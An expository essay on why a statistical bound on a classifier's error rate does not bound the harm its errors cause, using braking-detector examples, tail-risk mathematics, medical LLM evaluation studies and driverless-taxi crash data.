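# Error rates and harm: why a bound on how often a classifier errs does not bound the damage it does

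## What does a bound on a classifier's error rate promise?

A classifier is a function that sorts its inputs into classes. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the example of weather prediction, where the inputs are things like barometric pressure and cloud cover and the output is "rain" or "no rain". Spam filters and the pedestrian detectors in cars are also classifiers. Engineers train these functions by fitting them to examples with known answers, rather than writing them by hand, and then build the result into a larger system. A pedestrian detector is therefore a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from data, and it works alongside a camera, a brake controller and a lot of ordinary software.

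A trained classifier will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can list in advance the cases it will get wrong. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a fitted function does on new cases, offers a weaker guarantee, a limit on how often the classifier errs. Such a limit is attractive to anyone who has to show that a car or an aircraft is safe, but it does not limit the damage each error does, which can range from a jolt for the passengers to a death.

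### Errors, losses and costs

Training or judging a classifier requires deciding how bad each possible outcome is, and the loss function records that decision. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it as a function that takes a prediction and the true answer and returns a number, the loss from making that prediction when that answer is true. The simplest version is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for any right one. The average zero-one loss over all the cases that will come up, weighted by how often each comes up, is the probability of a wrong answer, or the error rate, ε. An error-rate bound is a statement, made with a stated confidence, that ε is no larger than some number.

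The mathematics does not require the zero-one loss. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, lists the loss function among the developer's choices, along with the training data and the family of models. A developer who cares more about some errors than others can give each kind of error its own weight in the loss. But the zero-one loss is a common choice, and the simplest bounds apply to its average.

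Severity needs a quantity of its own. Let C be the cost of an error on a given case, in whatever unit suits the problem, with correct answers costing nothing. The expected harm is then the average cost per case over all cases, right and wrong, and it splits into two factors:

expected harm = (error rate ε) × (average cost of an error)

An error-rate bound limits the first factor. It leaves the second wherever it happens to be.

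### The no-errors bound

Testers have to infer ε from a sample, because it depends on a distribution of future cases that nobody fully knows. The easiest situation to analyse is a clean test, in which the classifier answers all n fresh cases correctly.

Suppose the true error rate is ε. The classifier gets one randomly drawn case right with probability 1 − ε. If the cases are independent, it gets all n right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−εn). A high error rate therefore makes a clean test unlikely. Now pick a small number δ, the chance of being misled that the tester is willing to accept, set e^(−εn) equal to δ and solve for ε:

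ε = ln(1/δ) / n

A classifier with an error rate above ln(1/δ)/n would have a probability below δ of making no errors on n test cases. So if it makes none, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that its error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is just under 3, so 30,000 test cases without an error give a bound of about 1 in 10,000.

Medicine uses the same result as a rule of thumb. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out that if a surgeon has done n operations without seeing a certain complication, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is still 3/n. A hundred operations without the complication are therefore compatible with a rate of 3%.

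The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the error rate were above the limit, the classifier would get through fewer than one test set in twenty without an error. The 95% is neither ε nor the probability that the next answer will be right.

Much of the bound's appeal is that it holds for any classifier and any distribution of cases, so a tester can apply it to a neural network without knowing how the network works. The bound depends on the examples being independent, which in Langford's model is the only assumption that nobody can verify. Weather on well-separated days nearly satisfies it, but successive frames of a video do not, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will quite likely miss the same pedestrian in the next. 30,000 frames from one afternoon's drive therefore provide far less evidence than 30,000 independent tests. The developers must also commit to the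 classifier before they see the test cases, because the calculation no longer applies if they adjust it afterward. And the test cases must come from the same distribution as the cases in later use, which is a hard condition to meet for a car that someone tests in one country and sells in another.

If the classifier makes some errors in the test, a similar argument works with the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For a weather classifier that got 38 days out of 100 wrong, Langford calculates an error rate between 30% and 47% at 90% confidence. He also warns against the common shortcut of taking the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. If the classifier makes no errors in the test, that interval has zero width, as though the classifier were perfect.

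Similar reasoning is now applied to red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 prompts without a harmful answer to rule out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence. AdvBench, a test set of 520 prompts, is big enough for that. But by the no-errors formula, a model that gives no harmful answers on all 520 could still give nearly six in every thousand.

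*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a more elaborate guarantee, a bound on the probability that an AI system's next output contains a kind of failure that testing has not yet turned up. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough, which would invalidate a guarantee designed for a fixed number of tests. On a set of real sessions with coding agents, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. Here too a failure counts as 1 and anything else as 0, so deleting an important database counts as much as any lesser fault that the developer defines as a failure. The developer could narrow the definition to grave failures, and the guarantee would then cover those, but each would still count as 1 however much harm it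 did.

### Two braking detectors

An example with invented, round numbers illustrates how much this can matter. A car's emergency-braking detector decides whether to brake each time the car encounters something in the road ahead. One encounter in 1,000 involves a pedestrian. Braking needlessly does 1 unit of harm, and failing to brake for a pedestrian does 10,000.

Two detectors have each come through 30,000 independent test encounters without an error, so both carry the bound of 1 in 10,000. Detector A never misses a pedestrian but sometimes brakes for nothing. Detector B never brakes for nothing but sometimes misses a pedestrian. If each errs as often as the bound allows, they compare like this:

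| | Detector A (needless braking only) | Detector B (missed pedestrians only) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per million encounters | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of each error | 1 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm per encounter | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Pedestrians missed | none | 1 in 10 |

Detector B can miss a tenth of all pedestrians, as the last line shows, and still have an error rate of 1 in 10,000, because a million encounters contain only 1,000 pedestrians and all 100 of its errors fall on them. A test that only counts errors cannot distinguish it from detector A. The test's 30,000 encounters include about thirty pedestrians, and a detector that misses one in ten has roughly a 5% chance of detecting all thirty. Detector A has about the same chance of completing the test without an error when its error rate is at the limit.

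The test does catch cruder faults. A device that never brakes would have an error rate of just 1 in 1,000 and would still almost certainly fail the test. The bound allows the worse figure for detector B but does not imply it. Detector B might miss one pedestrian in a thousand, or none.

### From a wrong answer to an injury

The 10,000 units for a missed pedestrian summarize a chain of events, and engineers have names for the steps. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary of dependable computing, in which an error is a part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service. Many errors never cause a failure. Machine-learning researchers use "error" more narrowly, for a wrong answer from the classifier, and Delseny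 and colleagues note the difference in footnotes.

A classifier's wrong answer on a single camera image may change nothing if the car's braking system combines several images before it acts. If enough images go wrong, the car does not brake when it should, and the system has failed. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines terms for what can follow. A hazard is a potential source of harm, people exposed to a hazard are in a hazardous situation, and harm is injury, or damage to property or the environment. A pedestrian in front of a car that is not braking is in a hazardous situation, but the driver may still brake, or the pedestrian may jump clear. The guide therefore counts the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm as one of the factors that determine how probable the harm is.

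Whether an error leads to harm depends on the circumstances. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) examine this in automated driving in *The missing link*. Failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close to the car but benign when it is far away. In their example of a car waiting to turn left across traffic, the danger comes from a run of misperceptions over several frames, long enough for the car to start turning in front of an oncoming vehicle. They therefore define patterns of misperception, such as missing objects within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames of a drive, and try to bound how often the hazardous patterns occur in the situations where they matter. An error rate over all frames would count these together with misses that endanger no one.

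For the invented detector, suppose that one in twenty missed pedestrians is hit, and that a collision causes 200,000 units of harm. The average harm from a miss is then 10,000 units. This average would fall if drivers were more attentive and would presumably rise at higher speeds, although the detector and its error rate would be the same.

The chain also makes clear what the bound does deliver. If a certain harm can happen only after the detector has made an error, then it cannot happen more often than the errors do. A bound of 1 in 10,000 on errors is thus also a bound of 1 in 10,000 on encounters in which the detector's mistakes hurt someone, and often a generous one, because many errors fizzle out. This is a limit on frequency. Safety engineering asks for severity as well: ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the European Commission's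 *Article 3*, the online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, has the same pair. (In learning theory "risk" is the expected loss, whatever the loss may be. Under the zero-one loss it is the error rate, with no severity in it at all.)

Researchers have proposed error bounds as safety evidence with this definition in mind. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, note that engineers routinely estimate failure probabilities for hardware but have no practical way to do so for new software. They suggest that learning theory could provide such estimates for learned classifiers. Developers would train a classifier, estimate its error probability in controlled experiments and compute a generalization error bound. This bound is an upper limit on the true error rate, calculated by adding the error on the training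 data to a term that depends on, for example, the complexity of the model. If the bound was too high, developers would add data and repeat the process. They would then use the final bound to help calculate the probability of a hazard, which must stay below a tolerable hazard rate.

Kaindl and Kramer distinguish errors from harm. They define an error as a wrong answer and a failure as a complete loss of the component's ability to do its job, which a fault in the underlying computer may also cause. They state that the probability of failure must be calculated separately, and they keep severity as a second factor in the risk. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study of a warning system for taxiing aircraft, Pai (2025) instead treats every incorrect response as a failure. Under that assumption, Pai proves that the average zero-one loss of a two-class classifier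 equals its failure probability.

Kaindl and Kramer call theirs a vision paper, and it leaves a lot of work undone. They say the step from error to hazard becomes possible once the causes of the hazard are understood, but they give no worked example. They concede that the deep-learning bounds of the time were still orders of magnitude away from measured error rates. They also note that adding hand-picked difficult cases to the training data may break the assumption that training and test cases come from the same distribution. A bound from fresh test cases, like the no-errors bound, avoids the looseness of the deep-learning bounds, but it still requires test cases that resemble later use.

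Kaindl and Kramer want thresholds on both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, within the range of conditions the classifier is meant for. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the share of pedestrians missed would rule out a braking detector that misses one in ten. Checking that limit with the no-errors bound would require 30,000 encounters with pedestrians without a miss. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a pedestrian, that means about 30 million encounters on ordinary roads.

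## How much harm can fit inside a small error rate?

Detectors A and B have the same error rate, but B causes 10,000 times as much harm, only because its errors fall on different cases. An error rate therefore allows the most harm when the errors fall on the cases where mistakes are most harmful. This maximum can be calculated exactly, and it depends on how harmful mistakes are in those few cases.

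### Splitting the harm

Let C now stand for the harm an error would do on a given case, whether or not the classifier makes one. For a road encounter, C is 10,000 if there is a pedestrian and 1 if there is not. Let W be 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. The harm done on a case is W × C, and the expected harm is its mean over all cases, written E[WC].

In these symbols, the formula from the previous section is

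E[WC] = ε × E[C | error]

where the last term is the mean cost of the erroneous cases.

The same quantity also splits another way. The covariance of W and C, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is by definition E[WC] − E[W] × E[C]. Since E[W] is the error rate,

E[WC] = ε × E[C] + Cov(W, C)

The product ε × E[C] is the expected harm if the classifier's errors were uncorrelated with C, the harm an error would do in a given case. The covariance adjusts for any correlation, and is positive when errors are more common in cases where they do more harm.

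For the road encounters, E[C] is 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.999 × 1, or about 11. A detector that errs once in 10,000 encounters, with errors uncorrelated with C, would cause 0.0011 units of harm per encounter. Detector A causes 0.0001, so its covariance is about −0.001. Detector B causes 1 unit, so its covariance is 0.9989. The bound limits only ε. E[C] depends on the roads and the people on them, and the covariance depends on which cases the classifier gets wrong.

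### The worst placement of the errors

If a saboteur could choose which cases the classifier gets wrong, up to a total probability of ε, they would rank all cases by how much harm an error would do and work down from the most harmful until they reached that limit.

A short argument proves that nothing does more harm. Suppose that C varies continuously, so that some threshold t cuts off exactly the costliest fraction ε of cases, and call that set T. Any rival set A, also with a probability of at most ε, leaves out some cases from T, which cost at least t each, and takes in others from outside, which cost less than t. The cases it takes in are no more probable in total than the ones it leaves out. Therefore

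harm from A − harm from T ≤ t × (probability of A − probability of T) ≤ 0

Tasche (2000), in *Conditional Expectation as Quantile Derivative*, proves the matching result for averages, that no set at least as probable as T has a higher average harm. A less probable set can have a higher average, but it does less total harm because its cases occur less often.

The largest expected harm is thus ε times the mean harm from an error in the fraction ε of cases where errors do the most harm. This mean is called the tail average and has long been used in finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and list "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" among its other names. For a chosen probability β, the value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss will not exceed with probability β, and the CVaR is the mean of the losses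 beyond that amount. Rockafellar and Uryasev give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual values of β. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a β of 0.9999, much further into the tail.

It is easier here to label the tail average by the fraction of cases it covers, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) does. The result is then

largest expected harm = ε × CVaR_ε(C)

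Each cost in this formula is the harm an error would do in that case, even if the classifier gets the case right. Machine-learning papers often take the tail average of the losses that actually occur instead. For example, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the CVaR of a deployed language model as the expected severity of its most harmful outputs.

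The worst-case argument also appears in work on fairness. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) examine how badly a model could do on a group of people that nobody thought to check. They consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a stated share of the data, and the worst mean loss among them is again a tail average. In their example, a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they suggest a share of 5%, the size of the smallest racial group of patients aged 50 or over. In the harm problem, the erroneous cases take the place of the neglected group, with a share of perhaps 0.01%.

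### Tied costs

The braking example violates the assumption that losses vary continuously, because every missed pedestrian is assigned the same loss. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extend their definition to cover such cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show what goes wrong without the extension.

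If the error rate is 1 in 500, twice the frequency of pedestrians, then half of the most harmful 1 in 500 possible errors involve pedestrians and half involve ordinary encounters, so the threshold harm is 1. But every possible error does a harm of at least 1, so averaging everything at or above the threshold would give 11, the mean of the whole population. The correct method includes only enough of the tied cases to make up the 1 in 500, and gives 5,000.5.

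A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev handles ties automatically and is useful in its own right. Applied to harm, it says that for any threshold t at all,

expected harm ≤ ε × t + E[(C − t)₊]

where (C − t)₊ is the part of the cost above t, or zero if there is none. Each error is charged at most t, and all the cost above t in the entire population is added on top, as though the classifier got every one of those cases wrong. The best choice of t gives the exact worst case.

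With t at 10,000 and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a bound of 1 unit of harm per encounter. Detector B does that much harm, so it is as bad as the bound allows. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the worst case is 10 units, which occurs when the detector misses every pedestrian. A detector that was wrong every time would do 11 units per encounter, only a tenth more than the worst detector with 99.9% accuracy.

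### Knowing less about the costs

Few developers will know the cost distribution that far into its tail. They may have an estimate of the mean cost, which sounds like enough to convert an error rate into harm, but it is not. According to *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), which uses tail averages to study classifiers, the tail average of a non-negative quantity lies between its mean and its mean divided by the tail fraction. Multiplying the upper limit by ε cancels the division, and what remains is

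expected harm ≤ E[C]

If a classifier is always wrong, its average harm per case is the mean cost of an error. If we know only that mean, a small error rate doesn't guarantee less harm, because all of the cost might come from the cases the classifier misjudges.

A limit on the harm from any single error is far more informative. If no error can do more than B harm, the average error can't either, so the expected harm is at most ε × B, where ε is the error rate. *The Natural Banach Space for Version Independent Risk Measures* (2013) gives both limits on the tail average, one based on the mean and the other on the maximum.

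Between them lie bounds that use a moment of the cost, meaning the mean of C raised to some power p. A high moment is large if extreme costs are at all common, so a limit on it restrains the tail without ruling out any particular cost. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about the mean of a product, states that

E[WC] ≤ (E[W^q])^(1/q) × (E[C^p])^(1/p)

whenever p and q are greater than 1 and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since W is only ever 0 or 1, raising it to a power changes nothing, and E[W^q] is just ε. Replacing 1/q by 1 − 1/p gives

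expected harm ≤ ε^(1 − 1/p) × (E[C^p])^(1/p)

The last factor is the p-th-moment norm of C, which has the same units as C. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) gives the same limit as a bound on the tail average. If the p-th moment is at most M, the average over the worst fraction ε is at most (M/ε)^(1/p).

The power of ε determines how much a better classifier helps.

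| What is known about the cost | Expected harm is at most | A tenfold cut in the error rate cuts this limit by |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[C] | nothing |
| Second moment | ε^(1/2) × (E[C²])^(1/2) | a factor of 3.2 |
| Fourth moment | ε^(3/4) × (E[C⁴])^(1/4) | a factor of 5.6 |
| Ceiling B | ε × B | a factor of 10 |

In the braking example the second-moment norm is about 316. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000 the bound is 3.16 units per encounter, roughly three times the true worst case. At 1 in 1,000 the bound is 10, almost exactly the true worst case. Hölder's inequality is tight when the cost is constant on a set of probability ε and zero elsewhere, and the road encounters nearly fit that description because almost all of the cost falls on the one encounter in 1,000 that involves a pedestrian. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) uses a cost of this shape to show that a similar inequality,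 for a related measure of risk, cannot be improved. A better general bound than Hölder's therefore requires more information than the moment.

### Heavy-tailed costs

So far we have counted every missed pedestrian as the same 10,000 units of damage. In many kinds of accident, though, the damage is heavy-tailed, meaning that it varies enormously and the rare extremes account for much of the total.

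In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman compares the heights of people with the populations of towns. The tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city had at least 150,000 times as many inhabitants as the smallest town. Heights cluster around a typical value, so an average over a few hundred people summarizes them well. Town sizes don't cluster this way, and leaving out one big city can noticeably change their average.

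The Pareto distribution, or power law, is the standard model of a heavy tail. With a minimum cost of 1, the probability that the cost exceeds x is

P(C > x) = x^(−a)

where a is the tail index. Smaller values of a mean heavier tails. (Newman's exponent is for the density of the distribution and is larger by 1.) With a tail index of 1.5, half of all errors would cost less than 1.6 units, but one in 1,000 would cost more than 100 and one in a million more than 10,000. The mean is a/(a − 1), which is 3.

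Suppose a classifier with these costs errs on 1 case in 10,000. If its errors are unrelated to cost, the expected harm is 0.0001 × 3, or 0.0003 per case.

In the worst case, the threshold t satisfies t^(−1.5) = 0.0001, so t is 464. The part of a Pareto distribution above any threshold is also Pareto, with the same tail index but starting at the threshold instead of at 1. The mean above 464 is therefore 3 × 464, or about 1,392. Multiplying by ε gives an expected harm of 0.14 per case, 464 times the figure for errors unrelated to cost.

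For an error rate ε, the same steps give a worst case of 3 × ε^(1/3). Newman derives the cube root as the share of all wealth that the richest fraction ε of a population would hold. Here it means that the 1 in 10,000 cases where an error would do the most harm account for 4.6% of all the harm that errors could do.

| Error rate | Error-free tests needed (95% confidence) | Harm per case, errors unrelated to cost | Harm per case, worst case | Ratio |
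|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 464 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.00003 | 0.065 | 2,154 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.000003 | 0.030 | 10,000 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate lowers the worst case by a factor of only about 2.15, because the errors that remain may be the most harmful ones. Cutting the worst case tenfold takes a thousand times as many tests. The error rate would have to be one in a trillion to bring the worst case down to 0.0003, which is the harm done at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 when the chance of an error doesn't depend on how much harm it would do.

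Moment bounds are of limited help with heavy-tailed harms. A Pareto distribution has finite moments only for powers below its tail index, so with an index of 1.5 the mean square is infinite and the second-moment bound gives no limit. Using a power of 1.4 gives a finite bound, which limits the harm at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 0.5, about three and a half times the true worst case.

With a tail index of 1 or less, even the mean is infinite. Newman's estimates for the intensity of solar flares and the intensity of wars (battle deaths relative to population) correspond to tail indices of about 0.8. Any finite sample of wars has an average, but that average is a poor predictor of the next sample's, since a single extreme war can change it greatly. If the costs of errors followed such a distribution with no upper limit, the expected harm would be infinite at any error rate above zero,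 even if the chance of an error did not depend on its cost.

Real costs are unlikely to follow a Pareto distribution exactly. Newman points out that few quantities obey a power law over their whole range, and that some very uneven ones, such as the sizes of forest fires, seem to fall off faster than a power law at the top end. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns that quantities derived from an assumed law, as in the calculation above, can fit the data much worse than the law itself appears to. The factor of 464 comes from the assumed distribution, and for a real classifier it could be much smaller or much larger. Any estimate of it would depend on the part of the distribution with the least data.

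### From an error bound to a harm bound

An error-rate bound limits harm only when combined with a second fact, and the simplest one to use is a cap on the harm from any single error. If no error in the Pareto example could cause more than 100 units of harm, the expected harm at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 could not exceed 0.01, a fourteenth of the worst case without the cap. At lower error rates, this limit would fall in proportion to the error rate. If there is no cap, a limit on a moment of the harm distribution higher than the first also works, but the resulting bound falls more slowly than the error rate. In both cases, testers who are 95% confident that ε is below some value can be equally confident in the harm bound they calculate from it, provided that the cap or moment limit is correct.

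The alternative is to learn something about how errors and costs are related. Full independence would reduce the harm to ε × E[C], but a weaker condition also works. Suppose that the classifier is never more than k times as likely to err on a case as it is on average. *Fisher-Glass Learning* describes the tail average as the highest mean that anyone can obtain by reweighting the cases, when the weights average 1 and none exceeds 1 divided by the tail fraction. The probability of an error on each case, divided by ε, is a set of weights of this kind, and none of them exceeds k. It follows that

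expected harm ≤ ε × CVaR_(1/k)(C)

The tail average now covers the most harmful 1/k of cases, which may be a much larger group than the most harmful ε, with a lower average harm. In the Pareto example with k = 10, errors on the most harmful tenth of cases have a mean harm of 13.9, so the harm at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is at most 0.0014. This bound is a hundredth of the worst case, and it falls in proportion to the error rate as long as k stays the same.

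Detector B errs on one pedestrian in 10 and on one encounter in 10,000 overall, so it would fail any such condition with k below 1,000.

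## Do errors fall on the cases where they cost most?

Detector B does so much harm because all its errors fall on pedestrians. For a real classifier, the covariance between errors and harm could just as well be negative. Only measurement can show which it is, and a full measurement needs an estimate of the harm an error would do in every case, including the cases the classifier gets right. Few studies have these estimates. More often, researchers grade the harm from the errors that actually occurred. This gives the error rate and the average harm per error, which is enough to compare two systems but gives only limited evidence of why their errors fall where they do.

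### Fewer errors, more of them harmful

Patients have to follow rules about food and medicines for several days before a colonoscopy, and many get them wrong. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models could answer patients' questions about these rules. Each model was given a hospital's instructions and played both the patient and the adviser. For four of the models, raters with medical training checked the answers in 50 conversations.

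The raters called an error harmful if following the advice could plausibly lead to poor bowel preparation, a breach of the rules on medicines or fasting, or a cancelled procedure. An answer could contain more than one error.

| Model | Answers checked | Errors | Harmful errors | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 251 | 114 | 37 | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 237 | 58 | 30 | 51.7% |
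| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 28 | 11 | 39.3% |
| o3 | 231 | 17 | 11 | 64.7% |

Mistral Large made 6.7 times as many errors as o3 but only 3.4 times as many harmful ones, so an error by o3 was about twice as likely to be harmful. Judging by total errors would therefore overstate the benefit of switching from Mistral Large to o3 by a factor of about two. Compared with GPT-4.1, o3 made 11 fewer errors but the same number of harmful ones, so switching between those two would not reduce harmful errors at all.

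The counts are small. Of o3's 17 errors, 11 were harmful, so the 95% confidence interval for its harmful share runs from about 41% to 83%, even if the errors are independent. There is also no clear trend across the models, because Llama made twice as many errors as GPT-4.1 and a larger share of its errors were harmful. The models also answered different questions, since each wrote its own, and the raters found o3's slightly harder than most.

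Kaumenova and colleagues also used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to mark a much larger set of answers. They found that every model tested was less accurate on questions set in the last five days before the procedure, when the dietary restrictions apply. Mistakes are likely to do more harm in that period. Bad advice about a spinach salad presumably matters little twelve days before the procedure, but it can spoil the preparation two days before.

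The researchers also tried DeepSeek-R1 as a safety filter. Whenever it judged an answer incorrect, the patient would instead get a message saying to contact their healthcare provider. The filter cut the number of answers with a harmful error from 33 to 11 for Mistral Large, but it removed only one each for the two better models, leaving 8 for GPT-4.1 and 9 for o3.

GPT-4.1 and o3 together gave 19 answers with only harmless errors, and the filter removed 9 of them. It removed only 2 of their 19 answers with a harmful error. This may be because many of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to mention that the patient needs someone to drive them, and a checker that looks for false statements will miss omissions. The results also make the filter look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers did not count needless referrals against it.

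### Invented references and invented treatments

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models the same 100 questions about orthodontics and checked the answers for hallucinations, meaning content that no source supports. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one. The most common problem was a reference that the study's software could not verify. In 78 answers, the only problem was that the software's request to a database had failed. If those 78 are not counted as containing hallucinations, the rate falls to 74.2%.

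Allaf and Ozcan then sorted the errors by what a clinician might do after relying on them. An untraceable reference makes an answer harder to check. A description of a device that does not exist might waste time and money. An invented treatment protocol could change what happens to the patient. These clinical errors appeared in only 65 answers (13.0%).

The overall rate ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. The clinical rate ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed significantly on it after the authors adjusted for the number of comparisons. The authors conclude that the overall rate mostly reflects how a model handles references. Llama gave 10.8 references per answer, and searches found no trace of nearly half of them. Claude gave 3.0, of which 16% were untraceable.

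The gap between Llama and Claude narrows from 27 percentage points for all hallucinations to 6 for clinical ones, but it widens in relative terms. Llama hallucinated 1.4 times as often as Claude and made clinical errors 1.6 times as often. For every model, between 13% and 16% of the answers with a hallucination had a clinical one. The overall hallucination rate ranked the models in nearly the same order as the clinical rate, with only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 changing places, but it overstated how often an answer might affect treatment by a factor of about seven.

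That factor of seven depends on the authors' definitions. They drew up the severity tiers after the main analysis, and no clinician outside the team rated the answers. The share of answers with a clinical error ranges from 11.4% under a narrower definition to 43.6% under a broader one.

The questions were also far from typical, because 45 of the 100 contained something invented, such as a bracket system that does not exist, to test whether the models would accept it. Clinical errors appeared in 26.7% of the answers to these trick questions and in 1.8% of the others. Some of this difference comes from the scoring rules, since an answer could count as describing an invented protocol only if the question contained an invention. Even so, the overall rate of 13.0% is a poor guide to ordinary use, where few questions are trick questions.

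The clinical errors were also heavily concentrated on particular questions. If one model made a clinical error on a question, the others tended to as well, which was hardly true of hallucinations in general. The scoring rules explain part of this too. But where models share their worst mistakes, a second model checking the first will catch fewer of them than its overall accuracy suggests.

### When the average error is no worse

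In a third medical study, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) took the files of 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital and had two models write the senior physician's first ward-round record for each. Three emergency physicians graded these records and the physicians' originals without knowing which was which. The hospital's physicians made 1.38 errors per record, GPT-5.1 made 2.31 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp made 2.56.

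On a harm scale from 0 to 7, where 7 means a potential for death, the average error scored 1.32 for the physicians, 1.35 for GPT-5.1 and 1.38 for DeepSeek. The models erred more often, but their errors were about as harmful on average. Here, unlike in the colonoscopy study, the number of errors was a reasonable guide to the average harm. The worst errors are harder to compare, because records with a potential for permanent harm or worse numbered 2 for the physicians, 5 for GPT-5.1 and 8 for DeepSeek, and differences that small could easily be chance.

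All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones were available by December 2026. Newer models probably make fewer errors on the same tasks. It is an open question whether a larger share of those errors would be harmful, as with o3.

### Driverless cars

Road crashes provide much more data, sorted by how badly people were hurt. A crash differs from a classifier's error, since another driver may have caused it, but we can still ask whether a system that has fewer crashes also has fewer of the worst ones.

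*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which had reached 271 million miles by June 2026. Both comparisons cover the areas where the taxis operate and exclude freeways. The table gives approximate crash counts, calculated where necessary from the published rates and reductions.

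| Worst injury in the crash | Comparison | Driverless crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Teoh and colleagues | 43 | 118 | 63% |
| Non-fatal | Teoh and colleagues | 14 | 74 | 81% |
| Fatal | Teoh and colleagues | 0 | 1 | too few to tell |
| Any injury or death | Waymo | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 3 | 58 | 95% |

In both comparisons the reduction is larger for the more severe crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems (ADS), cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that shows the same pattern, with injury crashes 80% lower and police-reported crashes of all kinds 55% lower. About three of Waymo's 183 injury crashes involved a serious injury or a death, compared with the roughly ten expected if they had been as severe as human drivers' crashes. Waymo's crashes were both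 less frequent and less severe on average, which is the opposite of what happened with o3.

The types of crash help explain this. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell 96%, but front-to-rear collisions fell only 48% and made up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. The taxi was in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined. Many of the remaining crashes, then, are other people driving into the back of a taxi, often at modest speed.

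Some of the pattern has little to do with how well the taxis drive. Almost half of the taxis in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Nearly half of the taxis' crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

People often don't report minor crashes to the police, which makes the human rate for these crashes look too low and the taxis' improvement too small. Teoh and colleagues tried to correct for this by reading the description of every taxi crash and keeping only those that a reasonable person might have reported. Waymo instead raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so underreporting is more likely to have made the 95% too low than too high.

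Deaths are easier to count consistently than minor crashes, but they are much rarer. On the roads in the comparison by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash. By the three-over-n rule, the clean record shows only that the taxis' fatal crash rate was probably less than about three times the human rate.

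Showing that a fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers would take about 136 million miles without one. Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, but it counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet with half the human rate would average three, but a fleet at the human rate would also have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

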